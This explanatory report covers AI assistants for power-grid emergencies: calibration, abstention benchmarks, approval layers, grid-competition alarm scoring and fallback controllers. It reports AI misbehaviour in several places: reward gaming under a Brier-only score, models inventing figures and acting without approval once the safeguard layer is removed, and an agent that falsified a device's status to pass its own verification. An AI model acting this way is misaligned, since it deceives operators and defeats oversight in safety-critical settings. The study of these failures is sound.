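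Both terms are necessary. With the Brier score alone, the best average reward would be −p(1 − p), which is zero for an answer that is certain to be right and also for one that is certain to be wrong. A model could get a perfect score by giving nonsense answers with zero confidence. Something very like this happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026):

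| Reward used in training | Right answers | Calibration error | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.2% | 0.53 | 63% |
| Correctness only | 43.9% | 0.46 | 67% |
| Brier score only | 0.6% | 0.01 | 96% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 66.5% | 0.07 | 62% |

The model trained for correctness alone was about 90 percent confident on average and right 44 percent of the time. The combined reward removed most of that overconfidence and also produced more right answers. The last column is less encouraging, because choosing at random would score 50 percent. The combined reward did not make the model's confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An operator would know to be careful in general but not which answers to doubt, as with a general caution on every screen.

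*RL-ARC* (October 2026) also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning, which might help an operator see whether the doubt concerns the data or the conclusion. But like learning to defer, all these methods need cases with known answers, so developers would have to train on simulated emergencies and hope the calibration carries over to a new kind of storm.

### What current models do

Models have become much better since 2025 at declining factual questions they can't answer. The AA-Omniscience test subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, and declining to answer does not lower the score. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a score of 67, having answered 79 percent of the questions correctly. The test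 changed on November 7, 2026, so the 2025 and current scores are not strictly comparable.

Claude Fable 5.2's figures imply that about 12 percent of its answers were wrong and that it declined about 9 percent of the questions. When it could not give the right answer, it guessed more often than it declined. Gemini 4 Carbon is far more cautious. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that it has the lowest hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, of any model that answers at least 45 percent of the questions correctly.

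Which record is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. If Gemini 4 Carbon were right on only 45 percent of the questions, the minimum for that comparison, it would be wrong on about 2 percent. Its record would then be better than Claude Fable 5.2's if one wrong answer did more harm than about 3.5 right answers did good. A wrong switching action in an ice storm could easily do that much harm.

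Recalling facts is also easier to score than working with tools, where a reason to stop may appear halfway through a task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, built 263 pairs of tasks to test this. In one task of each pair, the model should act. The other differs in a single detail that should make it refuse or ask a question, such as a failed tool or two records that disagree. The model gets credit only for handling both correctly, so always acting and always refusing each score zero. The table gives the results for three of the 17 models:

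| Model | All pairs | Tool failure | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 49.2% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 76.1% | 30.0% |

Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of problem, and the best score on it was 40 percent. Such evidence is also common on a damaged grid, as MISO's staff found during the 2003 blackout.

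In 74 percent of the failures where the reason to stop appeared during the task, the models had already received that reason in a tool's output and went ahead anyway. Seven models cancelled a flight before flagging contradictory instructions about rebooking it. The models did not abstain significantly more often when a task would change something than when it only asked for a report.

These results, from July 2026, do not cover Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon, which may do better. Across the generations Liu and colleagues compared, Claude models improved on the abstention tasks by 13 percentage points and Gemini models by 22. GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at abstaining even as they got better at acting, so greater ability does not guarantee better abstention.

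### How grid assistants leave calculation to other software

eGridGPT and GridMind, both mentioned earlier, leave calculation to grid software. eGridGPT also checks the model's output on a *digital twin*, a computer model of a particular grid. GridMind's agents run solvers for contingency analysis, which tests the effect of losing equipment, and for optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest way to run power stations within the grid's limits.

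But neither project's publication describes software that blocks an unsafe action. That is the finding of Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, who compared earlier assistants before building their own. In September 2026 they reported tests on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. A layer of ordinary software stands between the language model and the grid tools and enforces four rules:

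1. The model can run only the tools on an approved list.
2. It can take only a limited number of steps per request, five by default.
3. No tool with side effects runs until the operator approves that exact request.
4. Every number in the results comes from the grid software or the request itself, with its unit and time.

To enforce the fourth rule, the layer gives the model each result as a numbered fact, such as F1. The model writes a sentence that refers to F1, and the layer inserts the value. If the model types a number itself, the layer withholds the sentence and shows the plain results. These checks add 12 to 16 milliseconds to a request that takes about two seconds.

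The main model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, is small enough for a company to run on its own computers. It completed 93.7 percent of tasks successfully in 590 runs. In a separate study of 1,416 runs, four models had success rates between 89.8 and 94.1 percent, and all four rules held in every run. Mylonas and colleagues then removed the layer and ran Mistral-Nemo again:

| Result with Mistral-Nemo | With the layer | Without the layer |
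|---|---|---|
| Actions that ran without the required approval | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Answers in which the data supported every number | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 172 of 186 | 88 of 186 |

The first row's result was almost guaranteed, since nothing was left to stop the actions. The second row is more informative about the model. Without the layer, the model also answered all 30 requests for missing data with invented values. But this comparison removed several protections at once. When Mylonas and colleagues turned off only the summaries of results and the check on the model's numbers, unsupported figures reached the operator in 9 of 132 runs. A stronger model would probably invent fewer figures, but an operator could not tell which answers contained them.

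### What the layer cannot guarantee

A number can come from the right software but be the wrong one for the operator's question. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs, the main model chose the wrong data or settings. For example, it gave the generation forecast when the operator had asked for demand, or simulated the neighbouring hour. All these numbers passed the fourth rule. The layer prints the source and time beside each value, so an operator could catch the mistake, but nobody has yet tested whether operators do. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test this in a control-room experiment.

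The layer also does not check that the network model fits the emergency. The Greek digital twin divides the measured total demand equally among 20 points on the network. This is a rough approximation on a normal day, but it could be badly wrong in an ice storm. Suppose five of the 20 points have lost power and the other 15 share a total demand of 5,000 megawatts equally. Each of the 15 draws about 333 megawatts, but the model would assign 250 megawatts to all 20. The solver would then calculate the wrong line loadings to several decimal places, and the layer would deliver them with correct units, times and sources, in compliance with all four rules.

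Approval has similar limits. An automated script played the operator and approved each proposal, so the tests show that the layer waits for approval but not that a person would judge the proposals well. In three runs, the model proposed simulating the loss of one line when the request had named two. An operator with dozens of alarms to handle could approve the simulation without noticing the missing line and conclude that the grid would survive losing both. The actions that required approval were also limited to outage simulations and forecasts, so none of them opened a breaker.

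### Whether grid benchmarks reward a justified refusal

An agent can also mislead an operator by stopping too soon. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, published in June 2026, Mylonas and colleagues asked agents to find the 20 most dangerous pairs of line outages on a small test network. There were 1,035 possible pairs, and each agent could check 80. The results are averages over eight versions of the network:

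| Agent | Pairs checked | Share of the 20 worst pairs reported with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: check pairs of heavily loaded lines first | 80 | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8% |
| Command-R | 19 | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1% |

Mistral-Nemo stopped and submitted a report with most of its checks unused. Command-R found more of the dangerous pairs but submitted a report in only one of the eight cases. The benchmark also measures whether agents claim more than they checked. None of the language models did so in these tests. The only agent that reported unchecked pairs was a script the researchers wrote for comparison.

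A list of dangers can give an operator false confidence even if the agent has checked every item on it. Mistral-Nemo's reports contained only pairs that it had checked, but they omitted almost all of the worst ones. An honest report would include a warning that the agent had checked only 28 of 1,035 pairs and that the rest might be worse. The benchmark penalises an agent for leaving out dangerous pairs, but gives no credit for this warning.

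Other power-system benchmarks do not reward caution either. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers 41 kinds of engineering task. The software that generates its hidden test cases keeps only those a reference program can solve, so refusing is never the right answer. An agent that leaves values blank fails, and its written explanation doesn't count towards the score.

*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on 300 questions about power equipment. The best, GPT-5.6-Sol, averaged 74.2 percent. A model that runs out of time or tool calls gets one last chance to answer from whatever it has found, and the score counts only correct answers. On questions that compare several devices, Kimi-K3 gave a properly formatted answer 98.7 percent of the time but a completely correct one only 2.7 percent. In a control room, nearly all of those answers would have looked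 finished but been at least partly wrong.

The Greek study's ten missing-data tasks come closest to scoring a justified refusal. The assistant passes if it looks for the data, finds them missing and reports this without inventing values. In three runs the model replied that the data were unavailable without having looked for them, and the researchers correctly counted these as failures. But the layer follows a fixed rule to refuse when fewer than half of the expected readings are present, so the tasks mostly test the layer rather than the model's own judgement.

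A better benchmark would use Liu and colleagues' paired design. Both versions of a task could show the same three lines down, but the network model would include the outages in one version and predate the storm in the other. An assistant would score only if it recommended an action when the model was current and refused or warned when it was outdated. Without such a test, developers who tune assistants to current grid benchmarks have the same incentive to encourage guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe.

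### Training the model or checking it from outside

The best argument for training is that nobody can write a rule for every reason to doubt an answer. For example, a repair crew might write in a note that a breaker has frozen. Numerical checks don't cover such notes, but a language model can connect the note with a switching plan that uses the breaker. The gains on AA-Omniscience also show that models can learn to decline many questions they would once have guessed at.

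A model's stated confidence is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where operators most need it. Developers can check that confidence only on problems with known answers, and in *AgentAbstain* the models often continued after receiving a reason to stop. A model can also corrupt the evidence it relies on. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) simulated power cuts in a home run by language models. One model could not reconnect a television plug, so it sent a message that changed the plug's status to "online" and later used that status to verify its work. The same behaviour with a circuit breaker's status could put a repair crew in danger.

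External checks do not depend on the model's honesty or ability. A company can replace the model and keep the rules, and engineers can inspect every decision afterwards. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes software that pauses before any action whose requirements are not met, then asks a question, runs a limited check or hands over to a person, depending on what is missing. Before a switching recommendation, for example, the software could require that someone has updated the network model since the last line tripped, and that measured flows agree with calculated ones. However, engineers have to think of each requirement in advance, and a faulty check could repeatedly pass bad advice or block good advice.

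Admitting ignorance and checking answers work best together if they catch different mistakes. Suppose that in an emergency, 60 of 100 recommendations are right. External checks pass all 60 and block 24 of the 40 wrong ones, so 79 percent of the remaining recommendations are right. Suppose the model then flags 8 of the 16 remaining wrong recommendations as uncertain, along with 12 of the right ones. Of the recommendations that reach the operator unflagged, 86 percent are right. If stale data affect both the checks and the model, the model may flag none of the 16 wrong recommendations but still flag the 12 right ones. The figure then falls to 75 percent, lower than with the checks alone.

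This suggests that external checks should determine whether a recommendation appears, however confident the model is, and that low confidence should only make the assistant more cautious. When confidence is low, the assistant should first run another calculation if one would help. This should add little delay, since the Greek system's grid software took about 0.2 seconds to respond. The assistant should show the operator a warning only if the uncertainty remains.

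Blocking a recommendation is still a form of deferral, so when only minutes are left, the assistant should instead show an action that engineers prepared before the storm and say which check failed.

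## Simulated grids: training an assistant to raise an alarm

In 2021, a competition for programs that run simulated grids began to give credit for well-founded warnings, something grid benchmarks for language models do not do. The French transmission company RTE had started the series, "Learning to run a power network", in 2019. Entrants submit programs called *agents*, which choose switching and generation actions themselves while a simulator calculates the effects. Early winners got through many difficult weeks but still caused blackouts. *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (Marot, 2022) concludes that no company would deploy such an agent on its own. RTE wanted an assistant that could tell operators when it was in trouble and leave them in control.

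### The 2021 competition

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the design and results of the 2021 competition, which attracted 100 participants. Each agent ran a grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. The grid had 36 substations, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). The agent could choose among more than 70,000 switching actions at each step and could also change how much the power stations produced. A line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes tripped, and the week ended in failure as soon as any customers lost supply.

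A second program, the *opponent*, disconnected lines at random times, about once a day on average, and kept each one out for two to eight hours. It attacked one line at a time from a fixed list of ten and was more likely to pick a heavily loaded one. Agents could simulate an action on the current grid before taking it, but they couldn't foresee the next attack.

The final score combined two parts:

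score = 0.7 × operating score + 0.3 × alarm score

The operating score covered the cost of running the grid, including blackouts. For the alarm score, an agent could send the operator an alarm that named one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used 1 unit of an attention budget, which recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours to send another.

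An alarm counted only if the grid failed between 10 and 60 minutes later. The organisers set the best time at 35 minutes, to give an operator time to study the problem and make an informed decision. They considered an alarm less than 10 minutes ahead too late for such a study, and one more than an hour ahead too vague. The budget and the time limits together made guessing unlikely to succeed. An agent that sent an alarm every 16 hours would have had about a 5 percent chance of hitting the 50-minute window.

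An assistant earned 100 alarm points for surviving the week, the same as for failing after a perfect alarm. It lost 200 points for failing without a valid alarm, as many as it earned for surviving two weeks.

### Working out one alarm score

For a failure with a valid alarm, the printed formula is:

alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| / 25) × area factor

The area factor is 1 if the alarm names the area where the cascade began and 0.67 if it names another. For example, an alarm sent 45 minutes before the grid fails is 10 minutes from the best time. Since 10/25 is 0.4, the alarm scores 60 points if it names the right area and 40 if it names the wrong one.

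The results don't match this formula. They list 56 points for an alarm sent 45 minutes ahead, which is what a squared timing penalty would give. With the penalty squared, an alarm for the right area earns 100 × (1 − 0.4²) = 84 points, and one for the wrong area earns two-thirds of that, or 56. The squared version also reproduces the scores of all the other valid alarms listed. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward* squares the timing penalty too, although its default area factor is one half.

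Squaring reduces the penalty for small timing errors. Any alarm that names the right area 25 to 45 minutes ahead earns at least 84 points. Naming the wrong area loses a third of the points, about twice as many as missing the best time by 10 minutes.

### What the best agents did

The two best agents survived the same number of weeks but used alarms differently. The figures for the right area are calculated from the individual scores.

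| Result | Winner | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks survived | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Valid alarms that named the right area | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Operating score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Final score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

The winner used a neural network to predict how each action would change the line loadings, searched for sequences of up to four actions, and simulated the most promising. It sent an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve the overload. The second agent looked one step ahead and chose the best action from a prepared list. Its alarms came partly from a rule that checked for overloads and missing lines, and partly from a network trained to judge whether an alarm was appropriate. It reacted to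 almost any overload, so it used up its budget more often.

In one January week, for example, the second agent sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the grid failed, which was too early to count, and had no budget left for another. It made a long series of switching actions that took the grid far from its usual layout. The winner got through the same evening with four actions and kept the grid running until 95 minutes before the end of the week. It had enough budget left to send an alarm 20 minutes before the grid failed.

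The winner raised no valid alarm in three of its failures. Its best alarm in those cases came 10 minutes before the grid failed, just too late to count. Marot and colleagues report that late alarms often followed an attack on a high-voltage line. Ten minutes' warning might still have been useful. The engineer who tested the ACAT recommender solved several simulated faults in less time, although he knew from the start that there was a fault.

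The alarms were much less accurate about location than about timing. Four of the winner's five valid alarms would have led an operator to look first in the wrong part of the grid. Picking one of the three areas at random would be right about a third of the time if only one were correct, so one correct location in five shows no sign of skill, though five alarms are too few to establish much.

Most of the winner's alarms were not followed by a failure within the hour. It ran the grid for about 132 simulated days and raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 alarms. An operator would have answered more than 15 alarms for each failure that had a valid one. Some of the other alarms may have been justified, because the agent could have found a remedy after sending the alarm, or a fall in demand could have prevented the failure. One interruption every day and a half seems tolerable, but operators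 could develop alarm fatigue if no failure followed most of the alarms.

The scoring also gave agents a possible reason to let the grid fail. An agent that had sent an alarm and expected to fail eventually could earn more alarm points by failing 35 minutes after the alarm than by keeping the grid running longer and then failing without a new alarm. Marot and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the failed weeks and found none. The larger weight on operating costs discouraged it, but an agent trained for longer against this score might still learn it. Krame Kadurha and colleagues held lines open to prevent simulated attacks, which shows how much an agent can gain from the details of a competition's rules.

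### Why better agents need better alarms

An alarm based on line loadings works best for an agent that does nothing. Marot and colleagues tested this by adding the same alarm rules to two agents. One never acted, while the other simulated many possible actions and chose one to relieve an overload.

The first rule sent an alarm if a line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second also simulated the loss of each line the opponent could attack, and sent an alarm if a predicted overload was severe enough and there had been no recent alarm. The table gives the number of successful alarms in 24 month-long scenarios.

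| Alarm rule | Passive agent | Active agent |
|---|---|---|
| A line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| The same, plus simulated loss of attackable lines | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

When the grid loses a line under a passive agent and another line overloads, the grid will almost certainly fail, so an overload is a good reason to raise an alarm. An active agent can often relieve the overload. A rule based on overloads still raises an alarm in these cases, which uses up the alarm budget and may leave no alarms for a problem the agent can't solve. The remaining failures are also harder to predict, because the agent has already dealt with the simple ones.

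Looking ahead helped the passive agent more because that agent would not respond to the next attack either. For the active agent, the rule would also need to predict whether the agent could find a remedy after the attack. The 2021 winner partly did this by raising its alarm only after its own search for a remedy had failed.

This matters for any company that improves an assistant after installing it. Suppose an upgraded recommender resolves 90 of 100 overloads instead of 60. The old overload alarm would then be unnecessary 90 times instead of 60. Engineers would need to adjust the alarm and measure it again after each upgrade.

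### Alerts for individual lines in 2023

In the 2023 competition, which RTE organised with the Île-de-France region, agents had to identify lines whose sudden loss they might not be able to handle. They no longer had to predict when the grid would fail. The grid had 118 substations and 186 lines, according to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), an account by Artelys, a company that took part. Agents could train on 832 simulated weeks.

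This kind of alert is close to the N-1 rule that operators already use. In the ice-storm example, the assistant might report that it has no remedy if line A fails. The operator could then reduce the flow on line B before the failure, instead of waiting for an overload. Naming a line also gives the operator a more specific starting point than naming a third of the grid.

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* sets out a reward for training agents to send these alerts. The simulator gives the reward after an attack, depending on whether the agent had already sent an alert for that line:

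| Result within an hour of the attack | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| The grid survives | −1 | +1 |
| The grid fails | +2 | −10 |

Suppose the agent puts the probability of failure after an attack at p. Ignoring the additional point for completing the scenario, its expected reward is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 with an alert and −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p without one. Sending an alert is therefore better if p is greater than 1/7, or about 14 percent.

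The penalties determine how cautious the agent should be. If an unannounced failure carried a penalty of 2 points instead of 10, an alert would be worthwhile only above a probability of one in three. A control room could set the penalties by estimating how much harm a missed warning and an unnecessary one would each cause. But as with the earlier decision rules, this works only if the agent estimates p well.

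The official competition score used a related measure for alerts. In its scoring code, RTE (2023) gave operating costs a weight of 60 percent, alerts 25 percent and the use of renewable energy 15 percent. Artelys gives these results for the top three:

| Entrant | Overall | Operation | Renewable energy | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
| Second place | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
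| Third place | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

In this table, Artelys won by 0.85 points because of its alerts, which were worth about 3 points more than the second entrant's after weighting. It scored slightly lower than that entrant on operation and much lower on renewable energy. Van der Sar and colleagues, however, list another team as the winner and Artelys as second. An alert score of 61.13 is not a percentage of failures predicted, and it can't be compared directly with the 2021 alarm scores.

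A separate part of the competition tested whether agents could adapt. Entrants trained their agents on a simple simulator, and the organisers then ran them on a more realistic one that the entrants hadn't seen. Artelys' score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then recovered to 63.29 after a little retraining. This was a useful test of performance on a changed grid, but its score left out alerts, so it couldn't show whether the agent sent more of them when it became less reliable, as an operator would need.

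### Predicting an agent's failures with a separate model

Engineers can also train a separate model to recognise when an agent is about to fail. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues did this in *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization* (2024), using the grid from the 2022 competition. They ran each of three agents through 1,662 scenarios ten times and collected 39,635 failures. One agent did nothing and failed in 99 percent of its runs. The other two changed the layout of substations when lines became heavily loaded, and each failed in about 70 percent.

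Lehna and colleagues then took snapshots of the grid 25, 15 and 5 minutes before failures. For comparison, they added snapshots from heavily loaded moments that were at least 30 minutes from any failure. The best of five models was LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It assigned 82 percent of the test snapshots to the correct group out of the four. When it only had to predict whether the grid would survive or fail, it was right 87 percent of the time.

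False alarms make this accuracy look less useful. Half of the snapshots in the sample came shortly before a failure, while on a real grid almost none would. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10 percent of heavily loaded but safe moments, and the grid is heavily loaded at a tenth of the five-minute checks. Operators would then receive nearly three false alarms a day, as in the earlier example of a detector with a 1 percent error rate. That is about twice as many alarms as the 2021 attention budget allowed, before counting correct ones.

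A higher alarm threshold would suppress some correct alarms, and the model was already weakest 25 minutes before failure, when an alarm is most useful. It misclassified 38 percent of situations at that point as safe, but identified danger with much more confidence 5 minutes before failure. Under the 2021 scoring, an alarm in the right area would earn 84 points at 25 minutes and 36 at 15 minutes, but at 5 minutes it would count as no warning.

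Some failures have few early signs that a model could detect. In 4,057 of the 39,635 cases, the opponent disconnected one particular line and the grid collapsed in less than 15 minutes. The agents couldn't reduce customers' demand, and only one generator could supply the affected area, so Lehna and colleagues describe this as a flaw in the simulator's design. A model could learn that the line was important, but it could not predict 25 minutes ahead that the opponent would disconnect it. An alert for that line, as in the 2023 competition, would be more useful than a prediction of when the grid would fail.

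The model also relied heavily on signs that operators can already see. Of its 30 most informative inputs, 16 measured how long particular lines had been overloaded. Control rooms already have alarms for overloaded lines, so the model's value lies in separating overloads that the agent can fix from those it can't. Comparing the model with a simple overload rule, with both limited to the same number of alarms, would test this.

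Such a model also has to match the agent it monitors. The type of agent was the seventeenth most informative input, because an active agent can manage an overload that might cause a passive one to fail. More than half of the do-nothing agent's failures involved disconnected lines, compared with 12 percent for each of the two active agents. Most of the active agents' failures followed extensive changes to the grid's layout. An operator taking over would first have to understand those changes.

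### Handing over to conventional optimisation

An alarm is less useful if the operator has no time to respond, so a controller could instead hand over to a fallback automatically. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, September 2026) describes a controller that does this in simulated *distribution networks*, the local networks that carry power from the high-voltage grid to customers.

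The controller works as follows:

1. A neural network called the *actor* proposes an action, such as new settings for generators, batteries and voltage equipment.
2. Several other networks, called *critics*, each predict a range of possible returns from that action. The return counts operating costs and penalties for breaking voltage or line limits. Each critic makes several predictions with random parts of its network switched off.
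3. The controller measures how wide the individual predictions are and how much they disagree.
4. If they disagree by more than a threshold, a conventional optimiser chooses the action. Otherwise, the actor's proposal goes ahead.

As in the forecasting ensembles described earlier, the width of the predictions measures aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between them measures epistemic uncertainty. For B predicted distributions P_b, Zhang calculates:

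aleatoric = (1/B) × Σ variance of P_b

epistemic = (1/B) × Σ W(P_b, P*)²

P* is the average distribution, and W is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose two critics both predict a cost of 100 with a typical error of 20. The aleatoric uncertainty is 20² = 400 and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If one instead predicts 80 and the other 120, with the same typical error, the aleatoric uncertainty is still 400, but the epistemic uncertainty is also 400.

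Only the second case would count towards a handover, since the optimiser can't predict the next cloud either. The measure also detects when the critics disagree about risk. If both predict a cost of 100, but one gives a typical error of 10 and the other 30, the epistemic uncertainty is 100.

During training, Zhang gave the program a bonus for trying actions on which the critics disagreed, so it learned more about unfamiliar parts of the simulation. After training, disagreement was instead a reason not to act.

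### Choosing the threshold

Zhang set the threshold using simulated conditions in which the actor performed badly. To find them, he compared the actor with a reference controller on scenarios held out of training. He selected the states where the actor's penalties or loss of reward were much larger than the reference controller's, then calculated how much the critics disagreed in each.

The threshold depends on how many of these bad states the designer is willing to miss. With 200 bad states and a tolerance of 10 percent, the threshold would be near the twentieth-lowest disagreement score, so the optimiser would take over in about 180 of them. Zhang had to set the threshold separately for every trained model, because the same score can mean different things in different groups of critics.

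This method is easier to justify than picking a round number, but it limits only missed handovers, not how often the optimiser takes over when the actor would have done well. It also needs examples of the actor failing, so the 10 percent tolerance applies to conditions like those the designer has already simulated.

### Results under unfamiliar conditions

The main tests used a low-voltage network with 907 connection points, 102 generators that the controller could adjust, and 13 batteries. Zhang exposed it to four kinds of unfamiliar conditions:

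- Noise or deliberate manipulation in the measurements.
- Surges in demand, sudden losses of solar power and price spikes.
- Changes in the rhythm of daily demand and solar output.
- Real records from elsewhere, including demand from London homes.

He also generated some milder cases that were closer to the training data.

The critics' disagreement separated ordinary days from unfamiliar ones very well, but only slightly better than simpler methods did. With 11 critics, disagreement was higher on a randomly chosen unfamiliar day than on a randomly chosen ordinary one 98.6 percent of the time. The figure was 96.7 percent for the Mahalanobis distance described earlier and 97.7 percent for the best of the simpler methods. A threshold that caught 95 percent of the unfamiliar days would also flag about 6 percent of the ordinary ones, or roughly 21 days a year.

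Disagreement was much better than the simpler methods at showing which unfamiliar days were harmful. Its rank correlation with the actor's loss of reward was 0.61, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship, compared with −0.16 to −0.22 for the simpler methods. Its correlation with excess penalties for breaking network limits was 0.46, compared with 0.04 to 0.11 for the others. This supports the earlier concern about distance detectors, since the days furthest from the training data were not reliably those on which the controller did worst.

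The table shows the results when the optimiser could take over. *Excess penalties* are the amount by which penalties exceeded the reference controller's in the states where the actor did badly.

| Tolerance for missed bad states | Test days with a handover | Excess penalties removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The optimiser was active on most test days, so even random handovers would have produced much of the improvement. If the optimiser removed all the excess penalties whenever it took over, handing over on a random 75.8 percent of days would leave about 24 percent of them on average. Handing over when the critics disagreed left about 6 percent. With the higher tolerance, it left 12 percent, compared with 38.5 percent for random handovers. This is good evidence that the handovers were well chosen, but a controller that needs its fallback on three days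 out of four has little independence in such conditions.

The actor has two advantages over running the network with the optimiser all the time. It can choose an action faster, and it learns to account for later hours, such as by keeping a battery charged for the evening, while the optimiser considers only the current step. But if the optimiser is quick enough for the network, letting it take over more often on ordinary days might do little harm and avoid some missed failures.

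The optimiser also depends on the network model and measurements. If a false reading shows too little demand, the critics may disagree and correctly trigger a handover, but the optimiser will then calculate the best settings for the wrong demand. Like ERCOT's weaker backup forecast in 2022, the optimiser could be a poor replacement unless engineers had tested it under the same fault.

### Whether these emergencies were unfamiliar

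The 2021 and 2023 competitions mostly tested agents in familiar kinds of difficult conditions. In 2021, agents trained on simulated data from every month of the year, and the opponent removed one line at a time from a known set of ten. Entrants could therefore prepare for every attack, though not for every combination of attack, demand and maintenance. The rules would not have let the opponent remove three lines together, as the storm does in the ice-storm example.

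Lehna and colleagues tested their failure predictor on 6,036 snapshots they called out-of-distribution, taken from the validation environment of the same 2022 competition. The model was right about whether the grid would survive 87 percent of the time, the same as on its ordinary test data. This shows that it had not simply memorised its training scenarios. But the unchanged accuracy also suggests that the new scenarios were similar to the old ones, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would do in a storm that changes how the grid behaves.

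Zhang's conditions were more clearly unfamiliar, especially the demand records from London. But they changed the measurements, daily patterns or prices and left the network intact, with no line down. The critics' disagreement might rise if a line were down, but they were trained on the same simulator and could also all give similar wrong estimates, as ensembles of forecasting models can.

A harder test would exclude a whole kind of emergency from both training and the choice of threshold. For example, developers could train on single outages, set the threshold on pairs, and test on three lines lost to ice in one region. They could also make some switches stick, so that an action that always worked in training sometimes failed. The agent would probably do worse in such a test, but it should send more alarms when it does, and send them early enough.

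### An operator represented by a budget

The 2021 competition simulated emergencies without an operator. When an agent sent an alarm, the simulator reduced the attention budget and continued, with nobody to study the problem, find a remedy or take control. An agent could earn 100 alarm points for a perfect alarm before a blackout, even if no operator could have prevented the blackout.

The budget is still useful because it forces an agent to be selective about its alarms. But each alarm uses 1 unit whether or not it is correct, and the budget recovers at the same rate in an emergency as on a quiet night. Marot and colleagues explain that a relevant warning should strengthen the relationship between operator and agent and an irrelevant one should weaken it, but the budget formula doesn't include this difference. A closer model might deduct more for each false alarm that follows another, or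 restore part of the deduction when an alarm proves correct.

Even then, the numbers would be guesses until someone measured them with operators. Developers could begin inexpensively with the 2021 results, replaying the winner's eight failed weeks with an operator in charge from the moment of each alarm, then repeating them with other operators who receive no alarm. The difference in how many weeks the two groups save would show whether 35 minutes is the right target, whether 10 minutes is too late, and how much harm raising an alarm for the wrong area does.

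## Testing an assistant before and after it enters the control room

A competition score can't tell a grid company how an assistant will perform on the company's own grid, in real storms and with its own staff. The company can find out in four steps:

1. Replay past storms that the developers kept out of training.
2. Make those storms worse than any on record.
3. Put certified operators through simulated emergencies in which the assistant is sometimes wrong.
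4. Run the assistant in the control room without showing its advice.

The order of the steps matters because finding a fault takes less time in the early ones. A replay takes a few hours of computing, while the last step can take a whole winter.

### Replaying whole storms

Developers often test a model on a random fifth of their records and train it on the rest. With storms, this makes the model look better than it is. If a hurricane crosses 200 counties, about 160 end up in the training data and 40 in the test. The model can then predict the 40 well from what happened in neighbouring counties on the same day, but those results aren't available before a real storm. This problem is called *data leakage* because information about the test cases has leaked into training.

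Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, measured how a model's error changes with the data used to test it. Their models predicted how many customers in each county would lose power, using data from 28 days of widespread power cuts in 13 East Coast states between 2018 and 2023. The researchers tested the same kind of model on a random fifth of the records, on a state left out of training, and on a day left out of training. The table gives the average error in customers per county.

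| Inputs to the model | Random fifth | Whole state left out | Whole day left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 1,807 | 2,186 | 2,766 |
| Weather and tree cover | 1,796 | 2,235 | 2,675 |
| Output of a weather foundation model | 1,720 | 2,530 | 3,347 |

The weather-only model's error was 53 percent higher on days it had never seen. A shortage of training data can't explain this, because leaving out one day in 28 removes less data than leaving out a random fifth.

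The random test also ranked the models wrongly. Of the three, the foundation model's output gave the lowest error in that test but the highest on unseen days, when its error nearly doubled, so a company that relied on the random test would have chosen the worst model for its next storm.

Winter storms were harder to predict than hurricanes. The models' predictions of the share of customers without power consistently beat a simple baseline only for hurricanes. But that baseline may have been unfairly strong, because in the tests on whole states it was the average outcome of the test cases themselves, which nobody could know in advance.

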